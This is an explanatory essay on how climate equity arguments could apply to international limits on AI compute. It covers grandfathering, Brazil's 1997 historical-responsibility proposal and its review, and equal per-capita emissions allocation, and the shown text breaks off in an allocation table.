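# Per-capita and historical-responsibility arguments from climate policy, applied to limits on AI compute

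## How shares of emissions and shares of compute are counted

If governments agreed to limit the computing power ("compute") used for artificial intelligence (AI), they would have to decide how much each country could have. In climate negotiations, China, India, Brazil and others argued for lighter burdens on the grounds that their people emitted less on average than people in rich countries, that they had emitted less in the past, and that their emissions accounted for less of the warming. Compute can also be divided by population and added up over the years, so a country with very little of it could demand a larger share on similar grounds. No government is known to have done so yet.

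An equity metric is a measurable quantity that helps to decide each country's fair share of a burden or allowance. No single metric captures how countries differ on carbon dioxide, according to Our World in Data's *Per capita, national, historical* (2023). Annual totals don't account for population, and current figures, whether total or per person, leave out past emissions.

### Flows, stocks and rankings

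Annual emissions are a flow, an amount per year, while the carbon dioxide in the air is a stock, the part of all past emissions that remains there. Our World in Data points out that the gas can stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so coal that British factories burned in the 1800s still adds to warming now. This is why the historical-responsibility argument counts past emissions.

Compute also has a flow, the chips a country buys this year, and a stock, the chips it has installed. But the stock of chips reflects a much shorter history than the stock of emissions. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that most of the world's stock would have shipped within the past two years even if no chip ever wore out. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If additions grow steadily by a factor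 *g* each year, the most recent *n* years account for 1 − *g*⁻ⁿ of everything ever added. With *g* at 2.5 and *n* at 2, that comes to 84 percent.

The UN's climate science panel estimates that about 58 percent of all human greenhouse gas emissions up to 2019 came before 1990, a figure the International Court of Justice cited in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A cumulative figure for emissions therefore covers generations, while one for chips mostly covers the last two years. A latecomer with money and a willing seller could change its place in the chip table quite fast, but no country could do the same in a ranking of emissions since 1850.

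Two hypothetical countries illustrate how much the choice of measure matters. Country A has 50 million people and industrialised early, while Country B has 500 million and industrialised late.

| Carbon dioxide emissions | Country A | Country B | Larger emitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 0.5 billion tonnes | 1 billion tonnes | B |
| This year, per person | 10 tonnes | 2 tonnes | A |
| Total since 1850 | 40 billion tonnes | 30 billion tonnes | A |
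| Total since 1990 | 20 billion tonnes | 25 billion tonnes | B |

All of these figures are correct, but B's negotiators would quote emissions per person and the total since 1850, while A's would quote this year's total and the total since 1990. If the two split a cost in proportion to emissions since 1850, A pays 57 percent. A's share falls to 44 percent if the count starts in 1990, and to a third if it covers only this year. If chips were counted instead of tonnes of emissions, changing the start date would make little difference, as long as it was more than a few years ago.

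Real countries also change rank when annual emissions are counted instead of cumulative ones. The United States has emitted 435 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1850, compared with 285 billion for China and 66 billion for India, according to The Guardian's *Historical cumulative fossil CO2 emissions since 1850* (2026). But China ranked first in annual emissions in 2020, according to the ranking that accompanies the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Each Country's Share of CO2 Emissions*.

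### The 1992 convention

Governments wrote several of these measures into the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992. Its preamble (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*) notes that developed countries produced the largest share of past and current emissions, that emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low, and that the developing countries' share would grow as they met their social and development needs. Article 3 then commits all parties to protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries in the lead. This means that every country must act, though their obligations differ. The convention sorts countries into lists. According to the UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers*, Annex I covers the industrialised countries that were members of the OECD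 (a group of mostly rich market economies) in 1992, together with Russia and other former communist states then moving to market economies. The OECD members in Annex I also form Annex II and must help to pay for action in developing countries, most of which are classed as "non-Annex I".

The principle does not provide a formula. The International Court of Justice reads it as calling for an equitable distribution of burdens that takes account of past and current contributions to emissions and each state's present capabilities and circumstances. The court held that the principle creates no new obligations by itself but guides the interpretation of existing ones. The court also did not treat the two groups of states established in 1992 as fixed. It recognized a range of countries between the most and least developed that have progressed considerably since then, some of which now emit a great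 deal and have the capacity to act.

The principle identifies which facts are relevant but not how much weight each should get, so negotiators dispute the weights. *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026) applies different definitions to the main datasets and finds widely different shares. The 42 current Annex I countries emitted 49 to 51 percent of all greenhouse gases between 1850 and 2024. Counting only carbon dioxide and excluding forests and land use raises their share to 62 percent. Counting all gases but starting in 1990 gives 36 to 39 percent. The datasets differ considerably on total emissions but agree fairly well on shares, so most of this spread comes from decisions about what to count and from when, and better measurement would not remove it.

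### Grandfathering, the default

Grandfathering shares out an allowance by letting each party keep its present proportion. Parties can use it without first agreeing on an equity metric or a theory of fairness. *What is grandfathering?* (Knight 2012) defines it as the view that past emissions strengthen a claim to future ones, and more exactly that each party may emit the same percentage of the total as before. Any agreement that every country should cut emissions by the same percentage from some base year is grandfathering, whether or not the negotiators use the word.

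Suppose countries A and B together emit 1.5 billion tonnes a year and agree on a limit of 1.1 billion. If each cuts by the same percentage, about 27 percent, A goes from 10 tonnes per person to about 7.3, and B goes from 2 to about 1.5, even though B already emits less per person. An equal allowance per person, the simplest of several per-person rules, gives everyone 2 tonnes, so B can keep emitting what it does now and A must cut by four-fifths. Total emissions, and therefore the effect on the atmosphere, are the same under both rules.

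Knight distinguishes three versions of the claim that past emissions should count. In the strong version only past emissions matter, in the weak version they only break ties, and in the moderate version they are one real consideration that others can outweigh. Knight places actual climate policy in the moderate category. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty with the first binding emission targets, held most Annex I countries to 92 percent of their 1990 emissions but allowed Australia 108 percent and Iceland 110, and it put no limit on poor countries. The choice of base year is a weakness in all such schemes. A cold country that had a mild winter in the base year would get too small an allowance for every winter after it.

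Philosophers have mostly dismissed grandfathering. Its strong form, applied worldwide, would deny poor countries the development they need to meet their citizens' basic needs. The usual defence is that high emitters will not sign anything else. Knight accepts that a government may be right to take the only deal on offer, but he compares this reasoning to paying protection money, which may be sensible for the victim but does not justify the racket. He gives more credit to an argument from welfare. People in high-emitting countries have jobs, commutes and habits that rely on energy, so a first small allowance above zero may do more good there than among people who never came to depend on it. He would still combine this argument with basic needs and ability to pay, so past use would have some weight in a fair scheme, but much less than it has under a uniform percentage cut.

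The equity metrics of the climate talks were tools for replacing this default. Past emissions raise a country's allowance under grandfathering, have no effect on it under an equal per-person rule, and lower it under historical responsibility. Brazil's proposal of May 1997 was based on historical responsibility. UNFCCC's *Scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal by Brazil* records its premise that a single year such as 1990 does not reflect a country's true contribution to climate change. Any scheme for sharing compute would also have to settle whether the chips a country already has should raise its allowance, lower it or make no difference.

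### Units of compute

Compute is a candidate for limits because governments can control it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast it with data, algorithms and finished models, which people can easily copy and share. Large collections of AI chips are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Chips are also physical goods, so sellers can refuse to supply them. The amount of compute can be measured, and a few firms dominate several steps of chip production.

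The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. A chip that performs a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second and runs at full speed for 100 days performs 8.64 × 10²¹ FLOP. Ten thousand such chips would perform 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time.

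"Accumulated compute" can therefore mean either the chips a country has installed or the total number of operations it has ever performed. Installed chips are capacity, so they resemble a fleet of power stations more than the carbon dioxide the stations emit. Total operations are closer to cumulative emissions, except that what remains after a calculation is the model or knowledge it produced, not a gas in the atmosphere.

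AI chips differ greatly in computing power, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips (8-bit is a low-precision number format common in AI work). Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

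The H100-equivalent is an exchange rate between chips, and the rate is open to argument, as it is in climate accounting. A tonne of methane counts as 27 to 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, although methane lasts only about a decade in the air. When Beynon and colleagues replaced tonnes with estimated contributions to warming, the Annex I share since 1850 fell from about half to 46 percent. The H100-equivalent is based on chips' specifications on paper and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both matter when a model is running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a newer index that includes them. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A country whose chips were strong on memory would therefore want a treaty to use the newer index, and its rivals would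 object.

Compute is also divided between training and inference. In training, a model learns from large amounts of data, and Sastry and colleagues call this the most compute-intensive part of developing one. Inference is running the trained model, often in many copies at once. Training is largely done once, while inference uses compute for as long as people use the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives figures from two companies. Google attributed 60 percent of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021 to inference, and Meta reported 65 percent for a language model in 2022. Both figures predate the mass use of chatbots and are a rough guide at best.

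One training run can serve any number of people, but the compute needed to run a model grows with use, so population size matters more directly to a fair share of compute for running models than for training them. The two uses overlap, though, because developers also run models as coding and research agents to help build the next ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how much AI research is done by AI, lists this internal inference separately from service to outside customers. A compute cap, meaning any agreed upper limit, will affect different uses depending on whether it applies to single training runs, installed chips or the world total.

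A national tally could assign a chip to the country where it is located, the country of the firm that owns it, or the country of the people who use it. The owner and the user can be different firms. As of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Emissions raise the same difficulty, since a factory in one country may burn coal to make goods for another, but Beynon and colleagues report that counting emissions by consumption would add only 2 to 3 percentage points to the developed countries' share. For compute the gap could be far larger, because a person can use a data centre on another continent just by exchanging text with it.

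If a cap allocated chips in proportion to each country's existing stock, a country that was behind would stay at its current share, even if it had been catching up quickly. Its government could object, much as critics of grandfathered emissions do, that the leading countries had built up their position when there was no limit and were now denying others the same opportunity.

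## The Brazilian proposal and responsibility for past emissions

In 1995 the parties to the climate convention agreed in Berlin to negotiate emission targets for the industrialised countries in Annex I in time for the Kyoto conference of December 1997. By the spring of 1997 many governments expected a joint cut of about 20 percent, but they disagreed on how to divide it. Some wanted a "flat rate", the same percentage cut for every country, which is a form of grandfathering. In its submission of 28 May, printed in UNFCCC's *Implementation of the Berlin Mandate* (1997), Brazil objected that a flat rate penalises countries that had kept their emissions low before the base year, because each further cut costs them more. Brazil proposed to divide the cut according to how much each country had warmed the planet.

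The formula applied only within Annex I, so developing countries would have had no targets. Brazil described the proposal as neutral towards itself, but Brazil also told other developing countries that the method mattered to them, because comparisons of annual emissions made them look more responsible than they were. In the scenario Brazil used, developing countries' annual emissions would match those of Annex I by 2037, but their contribution to warming would not catch up until 2162.

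### From emissions to temperature

Brazil argued that yearly emissions are a poor measure of responsibility for a gas that accumulates, though a reasonable one for smoke over a city, which clears quickly, so that its concentration follows the emissions. Its example was the 1991 burning of Kuwait's oil wells, which produced very high daily emissions for a short time but had a negligible effect on the climate.

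In place of a full climate model, Brazil offered a "policy maker model" in which two things accumulate. The first is gas in the air:

ρ(*t*) = *C* ∫ ε(*t′*) e^(−(*t* − *t′*)/τ) d*t′*

Here ε(*t′*) is what a country emitted in year *t′*, and ρ(*t*) is the extra gas in the air in year *t* as a result. The constant *C* converts tonnes into a concentration. The exponential term makes older emissions count for less, at a rate set by the gas's decay time τ. For carbon dioxide, Brazil put τ at 140 years, so about 80 percent of a 1990 emission would still be in the air in 2020. For methane, τ is about 12 years, so only 8 percent would remain.

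The second thing that accumulates is heat. The extra gas traps heat in proportion to its concentration, and the temperature rises with the sum of all the heat trapped so far:

Δ*F*(*t*) = *k* ρ(*t*)

Δ*T*(*t*) = α ∫ Δ*F*(*t′*) d*t′* = β ∫ ρ(*t′*) d*t′*

Δ*F* is the rate at which heat builds up at the surface, Δ*T* is the temperature increase, and *k*, α and β are constants. In this model a tonne of gas counts again for every year it stays in the air, which gives old emissions a lot of weight.

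A country's responsibility is its Δ*T* divided by the total for the group. The constants are the same for every country, so for a single gas they cancel out. The shares therefore don't depend on how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, which scientists at the time could only estimate at between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees.

Two hypothetical countries, C and D, show how the equations work. Each has emitted 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year since it industrialised, which was 150 years ago for C and 50 years ago for D. They agree to cut their joint emissions by 30 percent, or 60 million tonnes a year, and to divide the cut according to responsibility.

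| Measure of responsibility | C's share | C's cut (million tonnes) | D's cut (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions this year | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| All emissions so far | 75% | 45 | 15 |
| Carbon dioxide still in the air | 69% | 41 | 19 |
| Warming, by Brazil's 1997 equations | 88% | 53 | 7 |

C has emitted three times as much as D. Decay lowers C's share a little, because some of its oldest carbon dioxide has left the air. The second accumulation then raises C's share sharply, because its gas has had an extra century to trap heat. As a result, C has caused about seven times as much warming as D.

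### Targets and penalties

To turn responsibility into targets, Brazil compared two paths for Annex I as a whole, one in which emissions stay at their 1990 level until 2020, and one in which they stay there until 2000 and then fall steadily to 30 percent below that level by 2020. The joint target is the difference in modeled warming between the two paths. Each country would take on a part equal to its share of responsibility, which the parties would recalculate every five years. Since the target is an amount of warming, a country could choose which gases to cut and when. Brazil meant the results as a starting point for talks in which countries could still plead special circumstances.

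The national figures in the text illustrate a different target, the small island states' proposal of a 20 percent cut by 2010. They count only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement.

| Country | Share of Annex I emissions, 1990 | Share of Annex I responsibility | Cut by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.3% | 14.1% | 66% |
| Germany | 7.3% | 10.2% | 28% |
| United States | 36.9% | 42.3% | 23% |
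| Russia | 18.0% | 9.9% | 11% |
| Japan | 8.1% | 3.6% | 9% |

Each country's cut is the joint cut of 20 percent multiplied by the ratio of its responsibility to its emissions. Britain's ratio is 3.3, so its cut is about two-thirds. A joint cut of 30 percent would have required Britain to cut its emissions by 99 percent, though the five-yearly recalculation would have changed that figure.

The historical data behind the table were thin. Brazil had national emissions only from 1950 onwards, so it took each country's growth between 1950 and 1973 and projected it backwards to 1840. Japan's economy boomed in those years, so the method gave it hardly any emissions before the war, while slower growth in Britain produced a long history of emissions. A second UNFCCC (1997) copy of the text has slightly different results throughout, including a 63 percent cut for Britain and 2147 as the year of equal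 warming.

A country that exceeded its emissions ceiling would pay into a "clean development fund" for projects in developing countries. The rate was $3.33 for every tonne-year of carbon above the ceiling, a tonne-year being one tonne in the air for one year. A country that exceeded its ceiling by one tonne a year for five years would accumulate 15 tonne-years, because the first tonne would count five times, the second four times, and so on. It would pay $50, or $10 a tonne. Brazil considered $10 a tonne enough to encourage "no-regret" measures, meaning those worth taking for other reasons.

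Annex I countries could trade among themselves, so one that exceeded its ceiling could buy credits from one that stayed below. The fund would therefore receive money for developing countries only if Annex I as a whole missed its target. Brazil also capped each developing country's part of the fund at its share of the developing world's contribution to warming. In its illustration, China could draw up to 32 percent, India 9 percent and the Maldives 0.0007 percent. Brazil argued that the money should go where it could prevent the most emissions. At most a tenth could go to adaptation, so the countries most exposed to climate change had little to gain from the fund.

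### The technical review

The Kyoto conference did not adopt the formula. It referred the proposal to the convention's Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), and scientists from several countries began checking the calculations. In 1999, the Dutch National Institute of Public Health and the Environment (RIVM) published *The Brazilian Proposal and other Options for International Burden Sharing*, in which den Elzen, Berk and colleagues called the original method "scientifically incorrect".

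The main error was in the temperature equation, which added up trapped heat year after year without subtracting the heat that escaped. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, so its temperature eventually levels off if concentrations stay constant. The UNFCCC secretariat's 2001 review notes that Brazil's assumption holds only for very short periods, and that Brazil later corrected it. According to edie's *Climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries contribution to CO2 increases*, a trade-press account of the Dutch study, the original method implied a long delay between a rise in carbon dioxide and the warming it causes, while most models show a delay of a few years. As a result, the method overstated Annex I's contribution. The revised version still overstated it because it modelled carbon absorption by the oceans but not by plants and soils.

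The same correction can be applied to countries C and D. If the warming from each year's trapped heat fades with a time constant of 20 years (a round number chosen for illustration), C's share drops from 88 percent to 75. Simply adding up the tonnes also gives C 75 percent, so the elaborate model makes no difference in this case.

Brazil's illustration also left out methane, nitrous oxide and forest clearing, although its draft treaty text covered both gases. These omissions favoured developing countries, where most land clearing now takes place. Den Elzen and Schaeffer (2000), in *Assessment of major uncertainties in calculating regional contributions to climate change*, recalculated the shares with RIVM's own model. Brazil had attributed 88 percent of the warming up to 1990 to Annex I. With carbon dioxide from land use included, their central estimate was 65 percent, with a range of 57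 to 75 percent from uncertainty about land-use emissions alone. The choice of gases also changed the year in which developing countries' contribution would equal Annex I's, from 2065 with only fossil carbon dioxide to 2055 with all carbon dioxide and 2030 with methane and nitrous oxide added.

The choice of which effect of emissions to measure could not be settled by better science, even if the temperature equation could be corrected. Fourteen experts met in Bonn in May 2001 for the UNFCCC review and listed possible measures along the chain of cause and effect: current emissions, cumulative emissions, concentrations, trapped heat, temperature, the rate at which temperature is rising, and sea level. Each can be calculated, and each gives different shares of responsibility. Measures further along the chain are closer to the harm but usually less certain. Damage would be the most direct measure,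 but the experts thought it extremely difficult to quantify, and it probably rises faster than temperature.

Each choice predictably favours some countries over others. Den Elzen and colleagues found that indicators later in the chain favour developing countries, and that counting all gases and land use favours industrialised ones. The rate of warming is an exception among the later indicators because it puts most weight on countries with fast-growing emissions, such as China and India. Brazil had rejected emissions per person and per dollar of output, arguing that each government would pick whichever indicator suited it, but the same objection applies to temperature.

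The choice of start and end dates also affects each country's calculated contribution. *Responsibility for past and future global warming* reports that an early start date increases the Annex I contribution. It also means relying on worse data, since the Bonn experts judged emission records sufficiently reliable only from 1990 onwards. Because the climate takes time to respond, a count that stops today leaves out warming that gases already in the air have yet to cause. This understates the contribution of countries whose emissions have grown recently. The experts' remedy was to calculate the temperature at some later date, assuming that all emissions had stopped.

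A country's share of responsibility also depends on how the calculation treats the order of emissions. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide traps less heat when the air already holds a lot of it. If each tonne is attributed the effect it had when it was added, early emitters bear more responsibility per tonne than late ones, and den Elzen and Schaeffer found that this would considerably raise the Annex I share over the 21st century. If all tonnes count equally, the difference disappears. The physical effect alone is not a reason to hold a country more responsible for having emitted first.

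The method worked better for the job Brazil had designed it to do. When den Elzen and Schaeffer calculated shares only within Annex I, the results were "remarkably insensitive" to most of these choices, because the industrialised countries had similar histories and sources of emissions. The exceptions were the former Soviet Union and Oceania, where land use made up more of the total. A corrected Brazilian formula could probably have divided a joint target among rich countries, but it was much less reliable for dividing responsibility between rich and poor countries, which is what most people wanted it for.

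### Estimates of who caused the warming

José Miguez, an official at Brazil's science ministry, continued to use the original figures. His slides, *Responsibility and Climate Change*, show Annex I with 75 percent of emissions and 88 percent of the temperature increase. *The importance of historical responsibility in the context of the international regime* (Miguez and Oliveira, 2011) later added newer estimates from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, for carbon dioxide from energy between 1850 and 2005. In these estimates, Annex I accounted for 74 percent of the warming, China for 8.4 percent, India for 2.2 percent and Brazil for 0.8 percent.

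Brazil's figure is small partly because it leaves out deforestation. Den Elzen and Schaeffer, who included it, attributed at least 11 percent of the warming up to 1990 to Latin America as a whole.

The most recent estimate of the group's share, calculated by Beynon and colleagues in 2026, is lower still, at 46 percent. The drop from 88 percent comes from a corrected method, the inclusion of more gases and of land use, and three decades of rapid growth in Asia. For single countries, cumulative emissions are a reasonable guide to responsibility, because warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total amount emitted. By The Guardian's totals for fossil fuels since 1850, the United States has caused about one and a half times as much of this warming as China and six to seven times as much as India.

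India can still make a strong case from these numbers, but China's case is weaker than it was in 1997, at least when based on national totals. China has a much larger population than the United States, and Chinese researchers have since combined cumulative emissions with population to calculate national carbon budgets.

### From Kyoto to Warsaw

The fund had more success than the formula, but in a different form. *The Brazilian Proposal evaluated* (Berk and den Elzen, 1998) describes how negotiators in the final stages at Kyoto converted the fund into the Clean Development Mechanism, which let industrialised countries pay for projects that reduced emissions in developing countries and count the reductions towards their own targets. Brazil had wanted to penalise industrialised countries for missing their targets, but the mechanism gave them a cheaper way to meet those targets. By 1998 SBSTA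 had noted that the Kyoto decisions had overtaken this part of the proposal (UNFCCC, 1998).

The formula stayed with the technical experts for a decade. Governments showed limited interest, and when SBSTA invited them to submit scientific information for the 2001 review, none did. In 2003 Britain, Brazil and Germany organised a meeting that set up a research group called MATCH, short for Modelling and Assessment of Contributions to Climate Change, to test how far the results depended on their assumptions. SBSTA agreed in 2008 that this work made it possible to develop sound methods for quantifying historical contributions (UNFCCC 2008). It noted that land-use data were still uncertain, suggested that other negotiating bodies might find the results relevant, and closed the item. By then the remaining obstacle was political, since no body with the power to set targets had agreed to use the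 method.

Researchers had meanwhile considered applying the formula to every country. Den Elzen and colleagues pointed out that even the poorest countries would then have to start contributing at once, because every country has caused some warming. In *Differentiating future commitments on the basis of countries' relative historical responsibility*, Den Elzen, Schaeffer and Lucas tested an income threshold that could exempt the poorest countries. They found that its level affected the cuts required of Annex I even more than the choice of burden-sharing formula did. Developing countries therefore had reason to support applying historical responsibility to Annex I but to be wary of extending it to every country.

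Brazil tried again at the Warsaw climate conference in November 2013, with a more modest request. By then governments were moving towards an agreement in which each country would choose its own climate pledge. The Government of Brazil's *Development of a reference methodology on historical responsibilities by the IPCC* (2013) asked the conference to invite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science panel, to write a simplified method for estimating national contributions to warming. The method would count emissions since 1850 of all the gases in the Kyoto Protocol and from all sectors, including those missing from the 1997 illustration. Countries would submit their data by September 2014, and an expert group would calculate the shares. The results would not be binding, but governments could refer to them when choosing their pledges, and others could use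 them to judge those pledges.

The G77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, supported the request. The United States and the European Union opposed it, as Radhakrishnan (2013) reported from the conference in *UN climate talks*. The EU had long argued that a new agreement should reflect present realities. Radhakrishnan also criticized the method for measuring responsibility but ignoring countries' capability to act, although the convention's principle mentions both. The Paris Agreement of 2015 contains no formula for historical responsibility.

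In Warsaw, Brazil was asking for a calculation that SBSTA had already called feasible, so scientific disagreement does not easily explain the dispute. Even a non-binding table of national shares would have given critics an official number to use to criticize each pledge, and the United States would have ranked first.

### Should countries pay for the past?

Deciding who should pay for warming requires a principle for assigning the cost, as well as a calculation of who caused it. Brazil relied on the "polluter pays" principle, under which whoever causes a harm bears the cost of dealing with it. A second principle assigns the cost to those who benefited, whether or not they did the polluting. Both principles often assign the cost to the same countries, because industrialisation produced both the emissions and the wealth. They give different results for a country that burned a lot of coal in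 inefficient factories and stayed poor, or one that grew rich by trading with heavy emitters.

Miguez and Oliveira also argue that it would be unfair for developed countries, which faced no limit on emissions while they were growing, to impose one on countries that are growing now. This argument does not depend on anyone having done wrong in the 19th century, only on the principle that latecomers should not face a harder path because others used up the room for emissions first.

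A common objection is that people before about 1990 did not know the effects of their emissions and so cannot be blamed for them. Miguez and Oliveira reply that this argument suited the developed countries, which wanted to set aside their past emissions and protect their industries from new competitors. They also cite the convention, which calls for due consideration of countries' relative contributions to the greenhouse effect. The first reply questions the motive behind the objection but does not refute it. Miguez and Oliveira also overstate their case when they say that newly industrialised countries have not contributed to current warming, since they attribute more than 8 percent to China in their own table.

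A better reply separates blame from liability. If the roots of a tree crack a neighbour's wall, the tree's owner may reasonably have to pay for the repair, even without having known about the roots. The payment is not a punishment. Someone must bear the cost, and the neighbour has a stronger claim to be spared it. On this view, ignorance excuses a country from punishment or moral condemnation, but it does not shift the cost to countries that did even less to cause the problem. Critics answer that such strict liability is fairest when people know the rule in advance and can insure themselves or take care, which no government could have done in 1850.

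Ignorance about warming was also a matter of degree. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, and scientific advisers warned the American president about it in 1965. But governments did not necessarily know what a few scientists knew, and 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, is a defensible date for when ignorance stopped being an excuse.

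Starting the count in 1990 would leave much of the responsibility for past emissions in place, but would shift it between countries, because the Annex I share of emissions is much smaller from that date. Den Elzen, Schaeffer and Lucas found that a version of the Brazilian formula with this start date spread the cuts more evenly. Accepting the objection from ignorance would therefore greatly reduce the obligations of Europe and the United States, and much of the burden they avoided would fall on China and other countries whose emissions grew later.

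The other main objection is that it holds people responsible for what their ancestors did. Almost everyone who burned coal in 1900 is dead, and their descendants had no say in it. Many citizens of rich countries descend from people who lived somewhere else at the time. The usual reply is that states outlive their citizens. Taxpayers pay interest on bonds issued before they were born, and new governments inherit treaties their predecessors signed. By the same reasoning, a state can inherit responsibility for past emissions.

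This reply, that a state inherits its past, works well for Britain or the United States, which have had continuous governments throughout. It is much less convincing for the many countries that spent decades under someone else's rule. Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union had broken up by 1997, so Brazil divided their past emissions among the successor states in proportion to what each emitted in 1990. Its tables therefore gave Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania the same percentage cut as Russia, 10.98 percent, although the industrial policy behind those emissions came from Moscow.

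The beneficiary principle avoids the problem of ancestors because it is based on what living people have. Someone born in Manchester in 2000 emitted nothing in 1900 but grew up with the railways, hospitals and savings that coal helped to pay for. If a person inherits the proceeds of a harm, even one done innocently, it seems fair to ask for some of the proceeds back to repair the harm. One difficulty is that the benefits spread beyond the countries that produced the emissions. Countries that developed later could use medicines, machines and farming methods invented by earlier industrialisers, and no one has a good way to deduct these benefits from what the earlier industrialisers owe. A philosophical difficulty is that without the industrial revolution, different people would have met and had different children. Hardly anyone alive today would exist, so it is strange to say that the industrial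 revolution made them better off than they would otherwise have been. A defender can answer that the claim concerns unequal advantages that people hold now, and does not require a comparison with a world in which they were never born.

That answer turns historical responsibility into ability to pay. If responsibility depends on the advantages people hold now, wealth measures them more directly than past emissions do, and a rich country that emitted little should contribute as much as an equally rich country that emitted a lot. To keep the two principles apart, a government has to argue that causing a harm creates a duty even for people who did not know about it, and that states can carry such a duty across generations. Both claims are plausible for emissions since 1990, when governments knew about the problem and most of today's states already existed. They become weaker the further back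 the count goes, and the emissions data are also worst for the early decades.

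## Equal emissions per person, in one year and over a century

A country can also claim a larger share without holding anyone responsible for the past, by arguing that the atmosphere belongs to no one and so each living person has the same claim to use it. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi made this argument in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). The World Resources Institute had just published a ranking that put India, China and Brazil among the countries most responsible for warming. Oceans, soils and forests absorb about half of the carbon dioxide people emit, and the ranking credited this absorption to countries in proportion to their emissions. Agarwal and Narain divided the credit by population instead, which put India and China within their share.

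The philosopher Peter Singer, in *One World* (2002), compared the atmosphere to a sink into which a whole village pours its waste. The villagers don't need to limit what anyone pours while the sink drains freely, but they need a rule once it backs up. Singer saw no reason to give anyone a larger share than anyone else, so equal shares are the starting point and whoever wants more has to justify it. His argument requires that nobody made the air and nobody owns it, and neither is true of a computer chip.

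Some people can justify emitting more than an equal share. People need warmth, light and transport, and the emissions required to provide them vary by place. A family in Norway with hydroelectric power can live well on an allowance that would leave a family in a cold, coal-burning city without heat. Countries with large forests could also argue that the trees absorbing everyone's carbon stand on their land, so this part of the sink isn't common property. These are good reasons to adjust equal shares, but they don't support the existing distribution, in which people in rich countries emit several times as much as people in poor ones.

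### Gradual convergence

Equal shares from next year would force high emitters to make very large cuts at once. "Contraction and convergence", a plan from the Global Commons Institute in London, spreads the change over decades. Total emissions contract to a safe level. Each country's allowance starts at its current emissions (grandfathering) and gradually converges on an equal amount per person, which all countries reach in an agreed year.

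Convergence would make countries A and B from the first section equal only in the final year, after A had emitted far more per person. People in A emit 10 tonnes each a year and people in B emit 2. Suppose that both must be at 2 tonnes in 40 years and that A's allowance falls in a straight line. Over those years, each person in A may emit 240 tonnes and each person in B 80. A has also emitted 800 tonnes since 1850 for each of its present inhabitants, compared with 60 for B.

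China objected that the later a country starts to develop, the less convergence allows it to emit. Ding, Duan and colleagues documented the historical pattern behind this objection in *Control of atmospheric CO2 concentration by 2050* (2009), written for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In each rich country they examined, emissions per person grew very fast while it built its cities, roads and heavy industry. They grew about 5 percent a year in the United States from 1901 to 1910, 10 percent in Germany from 1947 to 1957 and 12 percent in Japan in the 1960s. Emissions per person peaked in Britain in 1971, in the United States in 1973 and in France and Germany in 1979. Countries that had yet to build their cities, roads and heavy industry would reach the stage of fast growth while their allowances were flat or falling. From 1900 to 2005 China emitted about 89 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person,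 roughly what an American or a Briton emitted between 1900 and 1907.

A later convergence date makes the gap larger. In *On the major proposals for carbon emission reduction and some related issues* (2010), Ding, Duan and colleagues simulated seven international plans. In one of them, by the Danish researcher Bent Sørensen, emissions per person converge around 2100. Between 2006 and 2050, that plan would allow 655 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in the United States, 116 in China and 62 in India.

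They also described a "trap" in plans that set percentage cuts for rich countries and a limit for the world but set no figure for poor countries, which get whatever remains. They used the range of cuts in the IPCC's 2007 report, 25 to 40 percent by 2020 for Annex I countries, as an example. With a 25 percent cut, people in Annex I countries could emit 283 tonnes each by 2050 and people elsewhere 85. With a 40 percent cut, they could emit 225 and 96 tonnes. Developing countries were pressing for the 40 percent cut, which would have given them only 11 more tonnes per person. China would have used up an average developing-country share by 2021 instead of 2019.

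### Counting the whole century

Chinese researchers proposed to equalise the total over a long period, including the part that has already passed. This is equal cumulative per-capita allocation, and it takes two steps:

*E*ᵢ = *B* × (*P*ᵢ / *P*)

*R*ᵢ = *E*ᵢ − *H*ᵢ

The world budget *B* is everything emitted since the start date plus everything the world can still emit by the end date. *P*ᵢ / *P* is country *i*'s share of world population, so *E*ᵢ is its entitlement for the whole period. *H*ᵢ is what it has emitted so far. *R*ᵢ is what it has left, and a negative *R*ᵢ is a debt.

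Suppose A and B together can emit another 52 billion tonnes, the amount they would emit in the convergence example. They have emitted 70 billion since 1850, so the total budget from 1850 onward is 122 billion.

| Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement, 1850 to the end date | 11 | 111 |
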